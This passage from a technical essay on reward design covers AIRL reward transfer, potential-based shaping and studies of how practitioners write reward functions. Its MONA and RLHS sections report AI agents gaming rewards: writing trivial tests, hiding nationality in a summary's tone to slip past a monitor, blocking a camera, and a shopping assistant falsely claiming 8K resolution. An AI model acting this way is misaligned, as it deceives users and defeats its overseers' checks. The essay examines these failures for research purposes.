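A bonus for being in a room is a state-only reward and can still fail, so "use state-only rewards", as people sometimes summarise this result, is incomplete advice. Suppose the designer gives the agent 1 for every step that starts in L. With the door open, an agent in L gets 11 by going to G and 10 by waiting forever, so it goes to G. The bonus also leaves the best action unchanged in every other room. With the door closed, an agent in S does better by going to L and waiting there forever, which gets it 9, than by taking the long route, which gets it 8.1.

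The theorem excludes this reward because it requires all the advantages to match, not only the best actions. In L with the door open, waiting has a true advantage of −1, but with the bonus its advantage is only −0.1. An algorithm can detect this difference only if the expert sometimes makes mistakes, and makes worse mistakes less often. Fu and colleagues assume such an expert, whose probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value. In the simplest case, the expert chooses an action worth 1 less than the best about 37% as often as the best one. If the expert waited in L only 37% as often as it took the best action, that would be evidence against the bonus.

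Human experts are unlikely to make mistakes so regularly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions, and that no realistic model of behaviour will be free of such mismatches. If an expert never errs in L, the algorithm cannot reject the bonus.

The constant matters too, as it did for learned advantages. Fu and colleagues treat it as harmless, but Knox points out that adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe only if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Most tasks that end at a goal, including the five-room building, don't meet this condition.

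### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues tested their method by learning a reward in one environment and training a new agent on it in another. They trained an expert agent on the true reward, which they hid from the learning algorithm.

In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, the method recovered a shaped advantage function. After the researchers changed the dynamics, the state-only reward still led to the best possible performance, while the action-dependent reward led to performance little better than acting at random.

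Of two larger tests, one changed the layout and the other changed the body. In the first, a point had to move through a small maze to a target, going round a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and for the test the researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

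| | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| New agent trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New agent trained on AIRL's state-and-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Old policy, learned by imitation and reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The agents in the last two rows tended to take the old path, which the wall now blocked, much as the stored table sends an agent to the closed door. With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. No expert had demonstrated that crawl, which is good evidence that the reward captured something closer to the goal than to the expert's method. Still, the ant scored well under half of what it did when trained on the true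 reward.

An older method in the same comparison still did poorly when restricted to states. It scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant, about the same as without the restriction, because it had trouble learning even the original tasks.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on the action and 891.9 with a state-only reward. This is probably because the benchmark's true reward depends partly on the agent's actions, for example through a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward cannot express. On Swimmer, another locomotion task, the score fell only slightly, from 139.1 to 136.4.

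Learned rewards of this kind have a second weakness, unrelated to dynamics. Late in training, the agent's behaviour is mostly competent, and the classifier may become less accurate at scoring a beginner's behaviour. Luo and colleagues argue that a new agent trained from scratch on the final classifier can therefore receive wrong rewards even in the original environment. Fu and colleagues had noticed the same tendency, and trained the classifier on a mixture of the agent's last 20 versions to reduce it. So when a learned reward fails in a new environment, the change of environment may not be the cause.

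### Whether a reward that transfers must be state-only

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward function disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong for the general reward functions they name, which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Adding potential-based shaping, computed from actual steps, to a state-only reward makes the reward depend on the next state, as in the closed-door example. But Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original under all dynamics.

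The counterexample in Fu and colleagues' proof shows that their argument is narrower than their claim. An agent in a room S can take action a, which leads to A, or action b, which leads to B, and it returns to S from either one. The true reward is 1 for being in A and −1 for being in B. An altered reward instead gives 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b, which leads to the same behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent trained on the altered reward keeps choosing a and ends up in B. But this altered reward is a stored table that assigns values to actions. If the program had given 1 for entering A and −1 for entering B, the swap would have done no harm.

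The converse does hold for reward functions that ignore the next state. If every action in a room leads to the same place and the true reward is state-only, all the actions in that room are equally good. A reward that gave those actions different numbers would break the tie and change the set of optimal policies. To preserve that set under all dynamics, a reward must give every action in a room the same number, which makes it state-only.

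A designer who writes a reward by hand can use shaping and still prepare for new dynamics, but the reward program has to measure where the agent actually ends up.

### What the training data leave open

An algorithm that learns a reward for next states as well as states and actions has another problem, because the training data include no steps that were impossible during training. With the door open, an agent that tries to go from L to G never stays in L, so the learned reward for that outcome could be 0 or 1,000. After the door closes, the agent stays in L every time it tries to go to G.

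Skalse and colleagues, in their work on invariances, prove a general version. It applies to data that stay the same when reward is redistributed between the possible outcomes of an action, including demonstrations by any of the standard kinds of expert. For any choice of numbers, one for each state and action whose outcomes have changed, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives those numbers, on average, in the new environment. If the dynamics differ in enough places, the data put almost no constraint on the task in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues mention training in a simulator as a typical case, since a simulator's dynamics usually differ a little from those of the real world.

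The theorem describes which rewards fit the data. An algorithm has to choose one of them, and most would not assign a reward of 1,000 to an event that never occurred. But then the result in the new building depends on how the algorithm chooses rather than on anything the expert demonstrated.

The theorem also requires the reward function to depend on the next state. If it depends only on the state and action, reward can't be redistributed among next states. The remaining ambiguity still includes shaping, and shaping stored in a table of states and actions fails when the door is closed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends an exact result of this kind to continuous states and actions. For fixed dynamics and a fixed starting distribution, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes to events that have zero probability under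 that behaviour. A designer who learns a reward from one environment must therefore choose between leaving out the next state, which builds in the old dynamics, and including it, which leaves some rewards undetermined.

Demonstrations by an expert who never makes a mistake constrain the reward even less. When the door is open, such an expert starting from S never enters R1 or R2. Skalse and colleagues show that the demonstrations then barely constrain the rewards in those rooms, except that entering them must not look better than the expert's route. Once the door closes, the agent has to go through both rooms.

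### Later conditions for transfer

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly in some settings. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that these studies blamed the condition about linked states, which they considered too idealised, or gaps in the proof that the method finds the right reward. Zhang and colleagues replace the condition with another. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the best policy, and let I be the identity matrix. Their condition is

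rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

which means that only a constant function of the state always keeps the same expected value from one step to the next. For a true reward that depends only on the state and a discount factor close to 1, they claim that a learned state-only reward is then disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

As stated, the condition looks too weak, because it tests only the moves that the best policy makes, while the argument about links also uses available moves it doesn't make. Suppose the chessboard robot's best policy is to tour all 64 squares in a fixed cycle. P then satisfies the condition, because a function that is constant along the tour must have the same value on every square. But the bonus for white squares still has no visible effect in training and still does harm once the robot can stand still.

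Zhang and colleagues show that the condition almost always holds in large environments if the transition probabilities are drawn at random, with all possible sets of probabilities equally likely. In such an environment the agent has some chance of getting from any state to any other in one step, so all the states are linked and the original condition holds as well. Real buildings are different, since most pairs of rooms have no door between them. Zhang and colleagues partly address this difference by obtaining similar results when they include some knowledge of obstacles.

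Their practical conclusion, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that much of the poor transfer comes from the algorithms that train the agent. They recommend a different algorithm for each environment. While learning the reward, the agent should train only on experience from its current policy, which makes the learned reward more stable. In the new environment, it should reuse old experience, which makes training more efficient. They report that this combination transferred rewards much better.

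Luo and colleagues object to state-only rewards for a different reason, that many true rewards depend on actions. Their method, DARL, lets the reward depend on both state and action but tries to keep information about the dynamics out of it. It encodes the state and the action separately and trains the encodings to carry as little information as possible about the next state. The reward could still include a penalty for using a lot of force, because computing that penalty doesn't require knowing where the force takes the agent. A reward for "the action that leads to G" should be much harder to represent. DARL also averages over past versions of the classifier, so that it can still evaluate unskilled behavior. In four simulated control tasks with changed dynamics, DARL's rewards agreed better with the true rewards than those of the comparison methods, and agents trained on them scored higher.

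Gathering evidence from more than one environment may be easier. An expert in the building with the closed door takes the long route instead of pushing at the door forever, which rules out the table of old advantages. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* credits Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity in this way. According to Luo and colleagues, Amin and Singh went further and showed that one can recover the true reward by changing the dynamics at will and watching the expert again each time. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical, and for a physical robot they are probably right. In a simulator, closing a door is easy, but someone still has to demonstrate what to do next.

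None of these conditions covers a moved goal. A state-only reward learned in the maze peaks at the target's position, so it can still work if a wall moves, but if the target moves, it will send the agent to the old place. The true reward has changed, and no analysis of the dynamics can reveal the new one. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that learns from demonstrations of many related tasks and can then infer the reward for a new task, though it still needs one demonstration of that task. The researchers also changed the dynamics after that demonstration while keeping the goal the same, and they report better results than existing methods on several control tasks.

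## Using reward to supply foresight

After the door between L and G closed, potential-based shaping still favoured the long route, as long as the program computed it from the agent's actual steps. This result assumed an agent that takes all its future rewards into account. Many agents look only a few steps ahead, because looking further takes too much computing time or because their designers want them short-sighted. To act well, such an agent needs immediate rewards that reflect later consequences.

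The simplest case is a *one-step agent*, which has a discount factor of 0 and so always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Under the true reward in the original five-room building, it has a reason to prefer one action only when it is in L or R2, where moving to G gives 10. In S and R1 every action gives 0, so it chooses at random. If it is equally likely to wait or to move to each neighbouring room, it takes 4 steps on average to get from S to G, while the shortest route takes 2.

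If the designer adds shaping with the optimal values as the potential, the reward for each action becomes its advantage. The best action in each room then gives 0 and every worse action gives less, so the one-step agent takes the short route without looking ahead. The same method works in any environment.

The theorem that potential-based shaping never changes the best policies does not apply here, because it requires the shaping formula to use the agent's own discount factor. With a factor of 0, the added reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would be just −Φ(s), which is the same for every action and gives no guidance. The designer used 0.9 instead, deliberately changing which policy is best for a one-step agent.

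### What the designer has to predict

The difficulty with this use of reward follows from three premises:

1. To guide a one-step agent, a reward must rank actions by their long-run consequences.
2. Those consequences depend on the dynamics and on what the agent does afterwards.
3. A one-step agent can't correct the ranking, because it takes no account of what comes later.

So the agent's choices are only as good as the designer's predictions, and it is easy to overlook that these must cover the agent's own later behaviour. Suppose the agent turns back half the time in L, perhaps because it takes random actions to explore. Setting out on the long route from S is still worth 8.1, but going to L first is now worth at most about 7.8. Shaping based on the optimal values still sends the agent to L, because those values assume that it goes straight from L to G.

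The closed door shows how a designer's mistake about the dynamics can trap a one-step agent. The old potential is 9 for S and R1, 10 for L and R2, and 0 for G. In S, the agent compares 0 for going to L with −0.9 for going to R1, so it goes to L. There it compares −1 for staying with −1.9 for going back, so it stays. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never leaves.

An agent that looks further ahead does better. The table gives the highest discounted total of shaped rewards that an agent in S can find for each first move and number of steps considered.

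| Steps considered | Go to L first | Go to R1 first | Wait first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −1.71 | −0.9 | −1.71 |
| All | −2.44 | −0.9 | −1.71 |

With two steps of lookahead the agent has no reason to prefer any move, and with three it takes the long route. The telescoping sum explains why. Over d steps, the shaped rewards add up to the true rewards for those steps plus

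γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting room and s_d the room the agent is in after d steps. The agent therefore uses the potential as an estimate of everything beyond its horizon, much as a chess program searches a few moves ahead and then evaluates the position. For an agent that plans without limit, γᵈ shrinks to zero and errors in the potential stop mattering.

But an agent in S that looks three steps ahead would find the reward of 10 at the end of the long route without any shaping. So in the closed building, the old potential is harmless only to agents that don't need it. A one-step agent with no shaping would wander from S to G in 14 steps on average, but with the old potential it never gets there. The invariance theorem covers only agents that plan fully, so it doesn't apply to agents that depend on shaping for foresight.

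### The same foresight as a first guess

An agent that learns values can recover from the old potential because, as Wiewiora showed, shaping affects such an agent only as a choice of initial value estimates would. Wiewiora advises setting the initial estimates instead of changing the reward, at least when the agent stores its estimates in a table. The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent has to find a goal. The number of steps needed to find the goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem if the initial estimates are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment has no randomness.

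After the door closes, the old potential is too high for S and L, which is better than being too low. Suppose a learner completely replaces its estimate for an action each time it tries that action. In L, it starts with an estimate of 10 for every action. Pushing at the closed door lowers the estimate for pushing to 9, and waiting lowers its estimate to 9 too, so by its third step in L the agent goes back to S. After lowering more estimates in this way, it takes the long route. The one-step agent stays in L because it has no estimates to revise.

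### When a limited agent needs a different goal

Experience can't remove some of an agent's limitations, such as having too little time to learn or being unable to observe what it needs to know. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function is best for such an agent. Given an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of environments it might live in, and a measure of lifetime success called fitness, they defined the *optimal reward function* as the one that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. Fitness itself is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly.

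It can do much better, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis found in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) with a simulated bird that eats worms. The bird lives on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Besides a reward for eating, the candidate reward functions could include a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus is 0.5 for an action last taken there two steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken there 100 steps ago.

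In one version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With eight steps of lookahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward outperformed the designer's own. With no lookahead, the bird acted randomly whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead.

In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could detect the worm only when standing on it.

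| | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.0086 |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Agent that keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than chance. It planned with a model learned from its own observations, which predicted food where the bird had eaten before, even after the worm had moved. The bird got stuck acting on these false predictions. The best reward gave the bonus nearly seven times the weight of eating, so the bird kept searching the corridors systematically, even though its model was as bad as before.

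Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping could not have fixed this. Such shaping preserves the best policy, and for a bird with this faulty model, the best policy under the designer's reward is to get stuck.

Even with this result, the designer has to predict consequences, because someone has to find the reward. Sorg and colleagues searched for it by running simulated birds in the same environment with many different rewards, so they could see what each reward led to before choosing one. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjust the reward during the agent's life, using its own experience.

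The best reward for a weak agent may also be wrong for a stronger one. An agent that could keep track of the corridors would probably spend too much time collecting the bonus for unfamiliar actions, since that bonus outweighs the reward for eating. Sorg and colleagues expect a separate reward to lose its advantage as the agent's limits disappear, which suggests designers should revisit such a reward whenever they improve the agent.

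Rewards of this type can still transfer between environments. In two further experiments, the bird's model was wrong about one part of the grid, because of a dark room in one and a strong fan in the other. The best rewards penalised being where the model made errors. In the windy environment, the reward found for the dark room earned 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, against 80.6 for the reward found for that environment and 33.5 for the designer's own. The dark-room reward transferred because it reflects a weakness the agent has in both environments, whereas a bonus for entering L is specific to one building. Two small grids are little evidence, though, and Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary.

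### Hunger, thirst and play

Singh, Lewis and Barto meant their definition to explain where animals' rewards come from. Natural selection takes the place of the designer, and fitness is reproductive success. Animals can't foresee how each act will affect the number of their descendants, so it helps if they find eating, drinking or exploring rewarding in itself.

In the 2009 experiment, food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. An agent gains fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and none for drinking. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and an agent that has drunk becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-only reward included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and with much larger ones, the agents spent so much time avoiding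 thirst that they ate too little.

This is a reward for a means, like the doorway reward in the warehouse. It worked because it was the right size and because every environment in the set had the same link between water and eating. The positions of food and water varied from one life to the next. The reward did not encode them, and each agent learned them through its value function.

A later experiment produced something like play. Two boxes stood in corners of the grid, and the agent could eat only by opening a closed box and eating at the next step. The boxes contained no food during the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life, so nothing it did in that period increased its fitness. The best reward function found still gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step when a box was just opening, instead of −0.05. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and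 was ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues point out that learning gradually removes the effect of a shaping reward, so shaping would be of little use here unless its effect lasted until the food appeared.

These are simulations of simple learners, so they show that selection could favour such rewards, not that animals acquired theirs this way.

### Approval from an overseer

Natural selection and a designer's search both need many complete lifetimes. If a decision's effects take forty years to appear, nobody can run enough trials to learn from them. Someone then has to estimate the effects in advance and reward the agent accordingly. The agent is limited by the quality of these estimates, but it may have nothing better to learn from.

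Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this limitation into a safety measure. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and expected future reward. A MONA agent chooses the action with the largest

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Farquhar and colleagues call the second term a kind of reward shaping. The result is a one-step agent whose foresight comes from a judge. They relate the idea to approval-directed agents, which Christiano proposed in 2014.

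The advantage is that a one-step agent has no reason to set up a later exploit. In the two-route example, a bonus of 3 for entering L from S makes a full planner shuttle between the two rooms forever. A one-step agent in L would get 10 for entering G and 0 for going back, so it enters G. The old potential in the closed building has the opposite effect on the two agents.

| | Bonus of 3 for entering L, door open | Old potential, door closed |
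|---|---|---|
| One-step agent starting in S | goes through L to G | stays in L |
| Full planner starting in S | shuttles between S and L | takes the long route to G |

Looking ahead lets an agent overcome a wrong prediction, but it also lets the agent find a loop in the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, none of them enough alone. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It may therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

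The researchers tested the method in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that nearly any code would pass. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the withheld tests, although it received the same rewards for each step. However, the researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at the task for training to improve it.

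In the second setting, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant it described the finances as a favourable ratio of debt to income, and for an English applicant with the same finances it warned of "very little disposable income". When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinary agent's accuracy dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent got about the best score possible without using nationality.

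The third setting is a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Unlike a MONA agent, an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes for twice the reward. The researchers calculated the approval from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, then added random errors to represent a worse overseer. The larger the errors, the more steps the agent had to consider to complete the task, but agents that considered too many steps blocked the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without the exploit. A designer of a real system would have to find that number without knowing what the exploit looks like.

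### What approval must leave out

The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested what goes wrong when it does. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's approval with a score for the decision that a separate, frozen model made when given the summary. The agent learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model, so the hidden message returned even though the agent was optimising only one step.

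*Process rewards* score each step in a language model's reasoning, as well as or instead of the final answer. Uesato and colleagues proposed them in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied them further in 2023. Process rewards alone do not prevent multi-step hacking. The ordinary agents in all three MONA settings received rewards for individual steps, but they maximised the sum over the whole episode, so they still gained from an early step that made later rewards easier to get.

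Having people score every step is expensive, so a designer may want to calculate the scores from outcomes. A program can finish a solution several times from a given step and count how often the answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues rule this out because an exploit that improves the outcome would also raise the step's score.

Such a count is also an estimate of value, which raises the problem of rewarding value instead of changes in value. Suppose a half-finished solution leads to the right answer 80% of the time. If the reward for each step is the success rate after it, ten redundant lines that leave the rate at 80% earn a total of 8 points without discounting. Rewarding the change in the success rate instead would give those lines nothing. This removes the incentive for padding, but the reward still depends on outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues object to.

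Leaving outcomes out of the reward can keep an agent from learning good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that strong players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer would not have approved that move, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the method rewards good long-term plans only when people understand them. It therefore excludes brilliant plans that nobody understands along with harmful ones.

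Single-step exploits also remain possible. In the programming task, the agent can write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise designers to make each step as large as they can while still evaluating it accurately. In January 2025 they did not recommend the method for systems then in use and preferred better monitoring.

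### Judging after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *RLHS* (2025). They argue that the overseer's prediction is the weak point because the agent can influence it. Customers who rate a shopping assistant straight after a conversation give it a good rating if they expect to be happy with the purchase, so training on these ratings rewards false promises. In one simplified example, an assistant trained this way claims that two televisions have 8K resolution when neither does.

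In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether the product meets the customer's needs. The judge rates the conversation only after seeing the result. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't improve the simulated product by describing it more favourably. During training, a language model also replaced the human judge.

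Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 people, who had to buy products that met a stated requirement. A purchase that did not meet the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
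| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they did not show that one assistant was misleading people. This is good evidence that customers' foresight can be a poor basis for reward. However, the task was simple, and each conversation led to one purchase with a clear result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulation may not capture a long chain of consequences.

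Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight solves the single-step problem of flattery or false promises but risks causing multi-step problems. Their experiment with the frozen model supports this. The two results are compatible because the agents controlled different things. The shopping assistant could change what the customer expected but not a television's resolution, while the loan agent could change the later decision through its summary. Hindsight seems safer when the agent can influence the judge more easily than the outcome, and approval in advance when the reverse is true. An agent that can influence both would need some other safeguard.

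### Whether foresight belongs in the value function

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding only the goal and putting any predictions in the initial value estimates, which suggests a simpler answer to all these difficulties. The closed-door case strongly supports this advice, since the learner left L after a few steps and the one-step agent never did.

The advice works when the reward is right and the agent can learn enough from experience. The bird had a correct reward and planned without limit, but it hardly ever ate because it could not observe the information it needed to make good predictions. Experience also cannot correct an agent's estimates of effects that appear only after training has ended.

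When the reward is wrong, a more accurate value function leads to worse behavior. A learner that receives 3 for each entry into L will correctly estimate that shuttling is worth more than going to G. The agents that blocked the camera or hid nationality in a summary had also learned what would earn them more reward later. MONA excludes this kind of learning by design, and a designer who does the same has to update the overseer's estimates whenever a door closes.

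The thirst experiment suggests that a reward can contain whatever holds in every environment the agent may meet, and the value function can learn the rest. In the five-room building, waiting is never useful, whether the door between L and G is open or closed. If the designer adds only a penalty of 0.1 for waiting, the one-step agent's average time from S to G falls from 4 steps to 3 with the door open, and from 14 to 9 with the door closed. The agent still wanders, but it now reaches G in both cases.

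## How people write reward functions and where they go wrong

Few designers derive a reward function from a theorem or search for one over thousands of simulated lives. Most write down a guess, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 had refined their latest one by trial and error. For the first version, 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 had borrowed somebody else's reward function, and 13 had built in knowledge of how the agent should behave. Only 10 had specified a performance objective for the task. (They could choose several answers.)

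Seven of them had caught an agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving. The second kind of change is meant to help the agent learn, but it can also change the task.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people each spend about an hour designing a reward function. They called the participants experts because all had used, researched or studied reinforcement learning, but 17 were doctoral students and 7 were undergraduates.

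The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, with runs of 200 steps. As before, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and the goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

A correct reward function was easy to write. It gives 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

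The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the true task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had written a reward function that didn't work in every layout. One participant gave a reward of −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. This works when the walk between food and water is short, but when it is long, the best policy under this reward function is to stay near the water and remain hungry.

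The test compares only best policies, so the share of reward functions that misranked some worse policies may be higher than 53%.

### Grading situations one at a time

Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by judging how good each situation was. One considered being neither hungry nor thirsty best and gave it 1, and considered being both worst and gave it −1. This participant thought thirst was worse than hunger, and gave 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to drink forever, because an agent at the water earns 0.3 on most steps, while one that sets out for the food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back.

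Each grade sounds reasonable, but the agent maximises a sum of grades. Only 30% of the participants said anything about rewards adding up.

Consider a robot that washes plates one at a time. A plate is dirty, then soaking, then clean. After one step a waiter takes the clean plate and leaves a dirty one. The robot can leave a plate soaking for as long as it likes. The designer wants clean plates and grades the situations in the obvious order: −1 for a dirty plate, 0.5 for a soaking plate and 1 for a clean one. Over 30 steps without discounting, the totals are:

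| | Total reward | Clean plates |
|---|---|---|
| Wash every plate | 5 | 10 |
| Leave the first plate soaking | 13.5 | 0 |

Washing a plate takes three steps and earns −1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5, or about 0.17 per step. Soaking earns 0.5 per step, so the robot earns the most reward by never finishing a plate.

An agent that chose actions only by the grade of the next situation would wash every plate, because 0.5 is better than −1 and 1 is better than 0.5. The same grades define a bad task for an agent that maximizes their sum.

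If soaking has a grade of s, a full cycle earns a total of s over three steps, so washing is better in the long run only when s/3 > s, that is, when s is negative. A grade of −0.1 would keep the designer's order and give the right behaviour. But this limit depends on how quickly the waiter collects clean plates. If the waiter takes two steps, a cycle earns 1 + s over four steps and any s below 1/3 works, so a grade of 0.2 gives the right behaviour with the slow waiter but not with the fast one.

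The designer could instead use the grades as a potential and add a true reward of 1 for each clean plate. The changes in grade are +1.5, +0.5 and −2, which sum to zero over a cycle, so washing earns 1 per plate and soaking earns nothing.

A judgement of how good a situation is resembles a value more than a reward. The participants, who wrote their reward functions by hand, thus seem to have made the same mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe in learned reward functions. The mistake isn't limited to people trained in the field, since Booth and colleagues point to a 2015 study by Knox and Stone in which non-experts who gave an agent feedback were similarly short-sighted.

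### Rewards tuned to one learner

Trial and error can also produce a reward function that suits one learning algorithm and few others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In an extreme case, the agent spent about 28 steps per run without hunger under the rejected function and 0.2 under the chosen one. The criterion is lenient, though, because "clearly better" meant a gain of four steps per run, and a participant who had tried four functions had three rejected ones, any of which could meet it with any of the three algorithms.

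The computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same grid and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the true task. They then changed one setting and ranked them again. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, agents spent about 6 steps per run not hungry at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8.

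Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so the result partly reflects a change of task and not only overfitting. But changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience moves the agent's estimates, does not change the task, and the correlation was still only 0.11. Some of the disorder must be due to chance, since each score averaged only ten training runs. But when the researchers retrained agents on the most extreme cases many more times, the differences remained.

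In a smaller comparison of four algorithms on 107 reward functions, the plain true reward was the best choice for two of them.

Booth and colleagues conclude that designers should write two reward functions, one to state the problem and one to tune as part of the learning algorithm. They can then adjust the second to suit the learner and still judge the learner by the first.

### A reward that accepts a crash

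The grid was a toy problem, but published work on self-driving cars contained similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in depth, usually after writing to the researchers for missing details. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

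| Check | What the driving papers showed |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for means without a guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 examined in depth discussed a guarantee |
| Does it prefer the outcomes that people prefer? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 did by the standard of human drivers |
| Does the trained agent exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases; one car kept to the middle of the track when it should not have |
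| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is a typical example |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count; collisions and repair costs overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 who described their process had |
| Is the description of the problem complete? | 1 of 10 was |

The check on preferences compares a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the original reward function gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracted 2 points for fully leaving the lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes halfway earns

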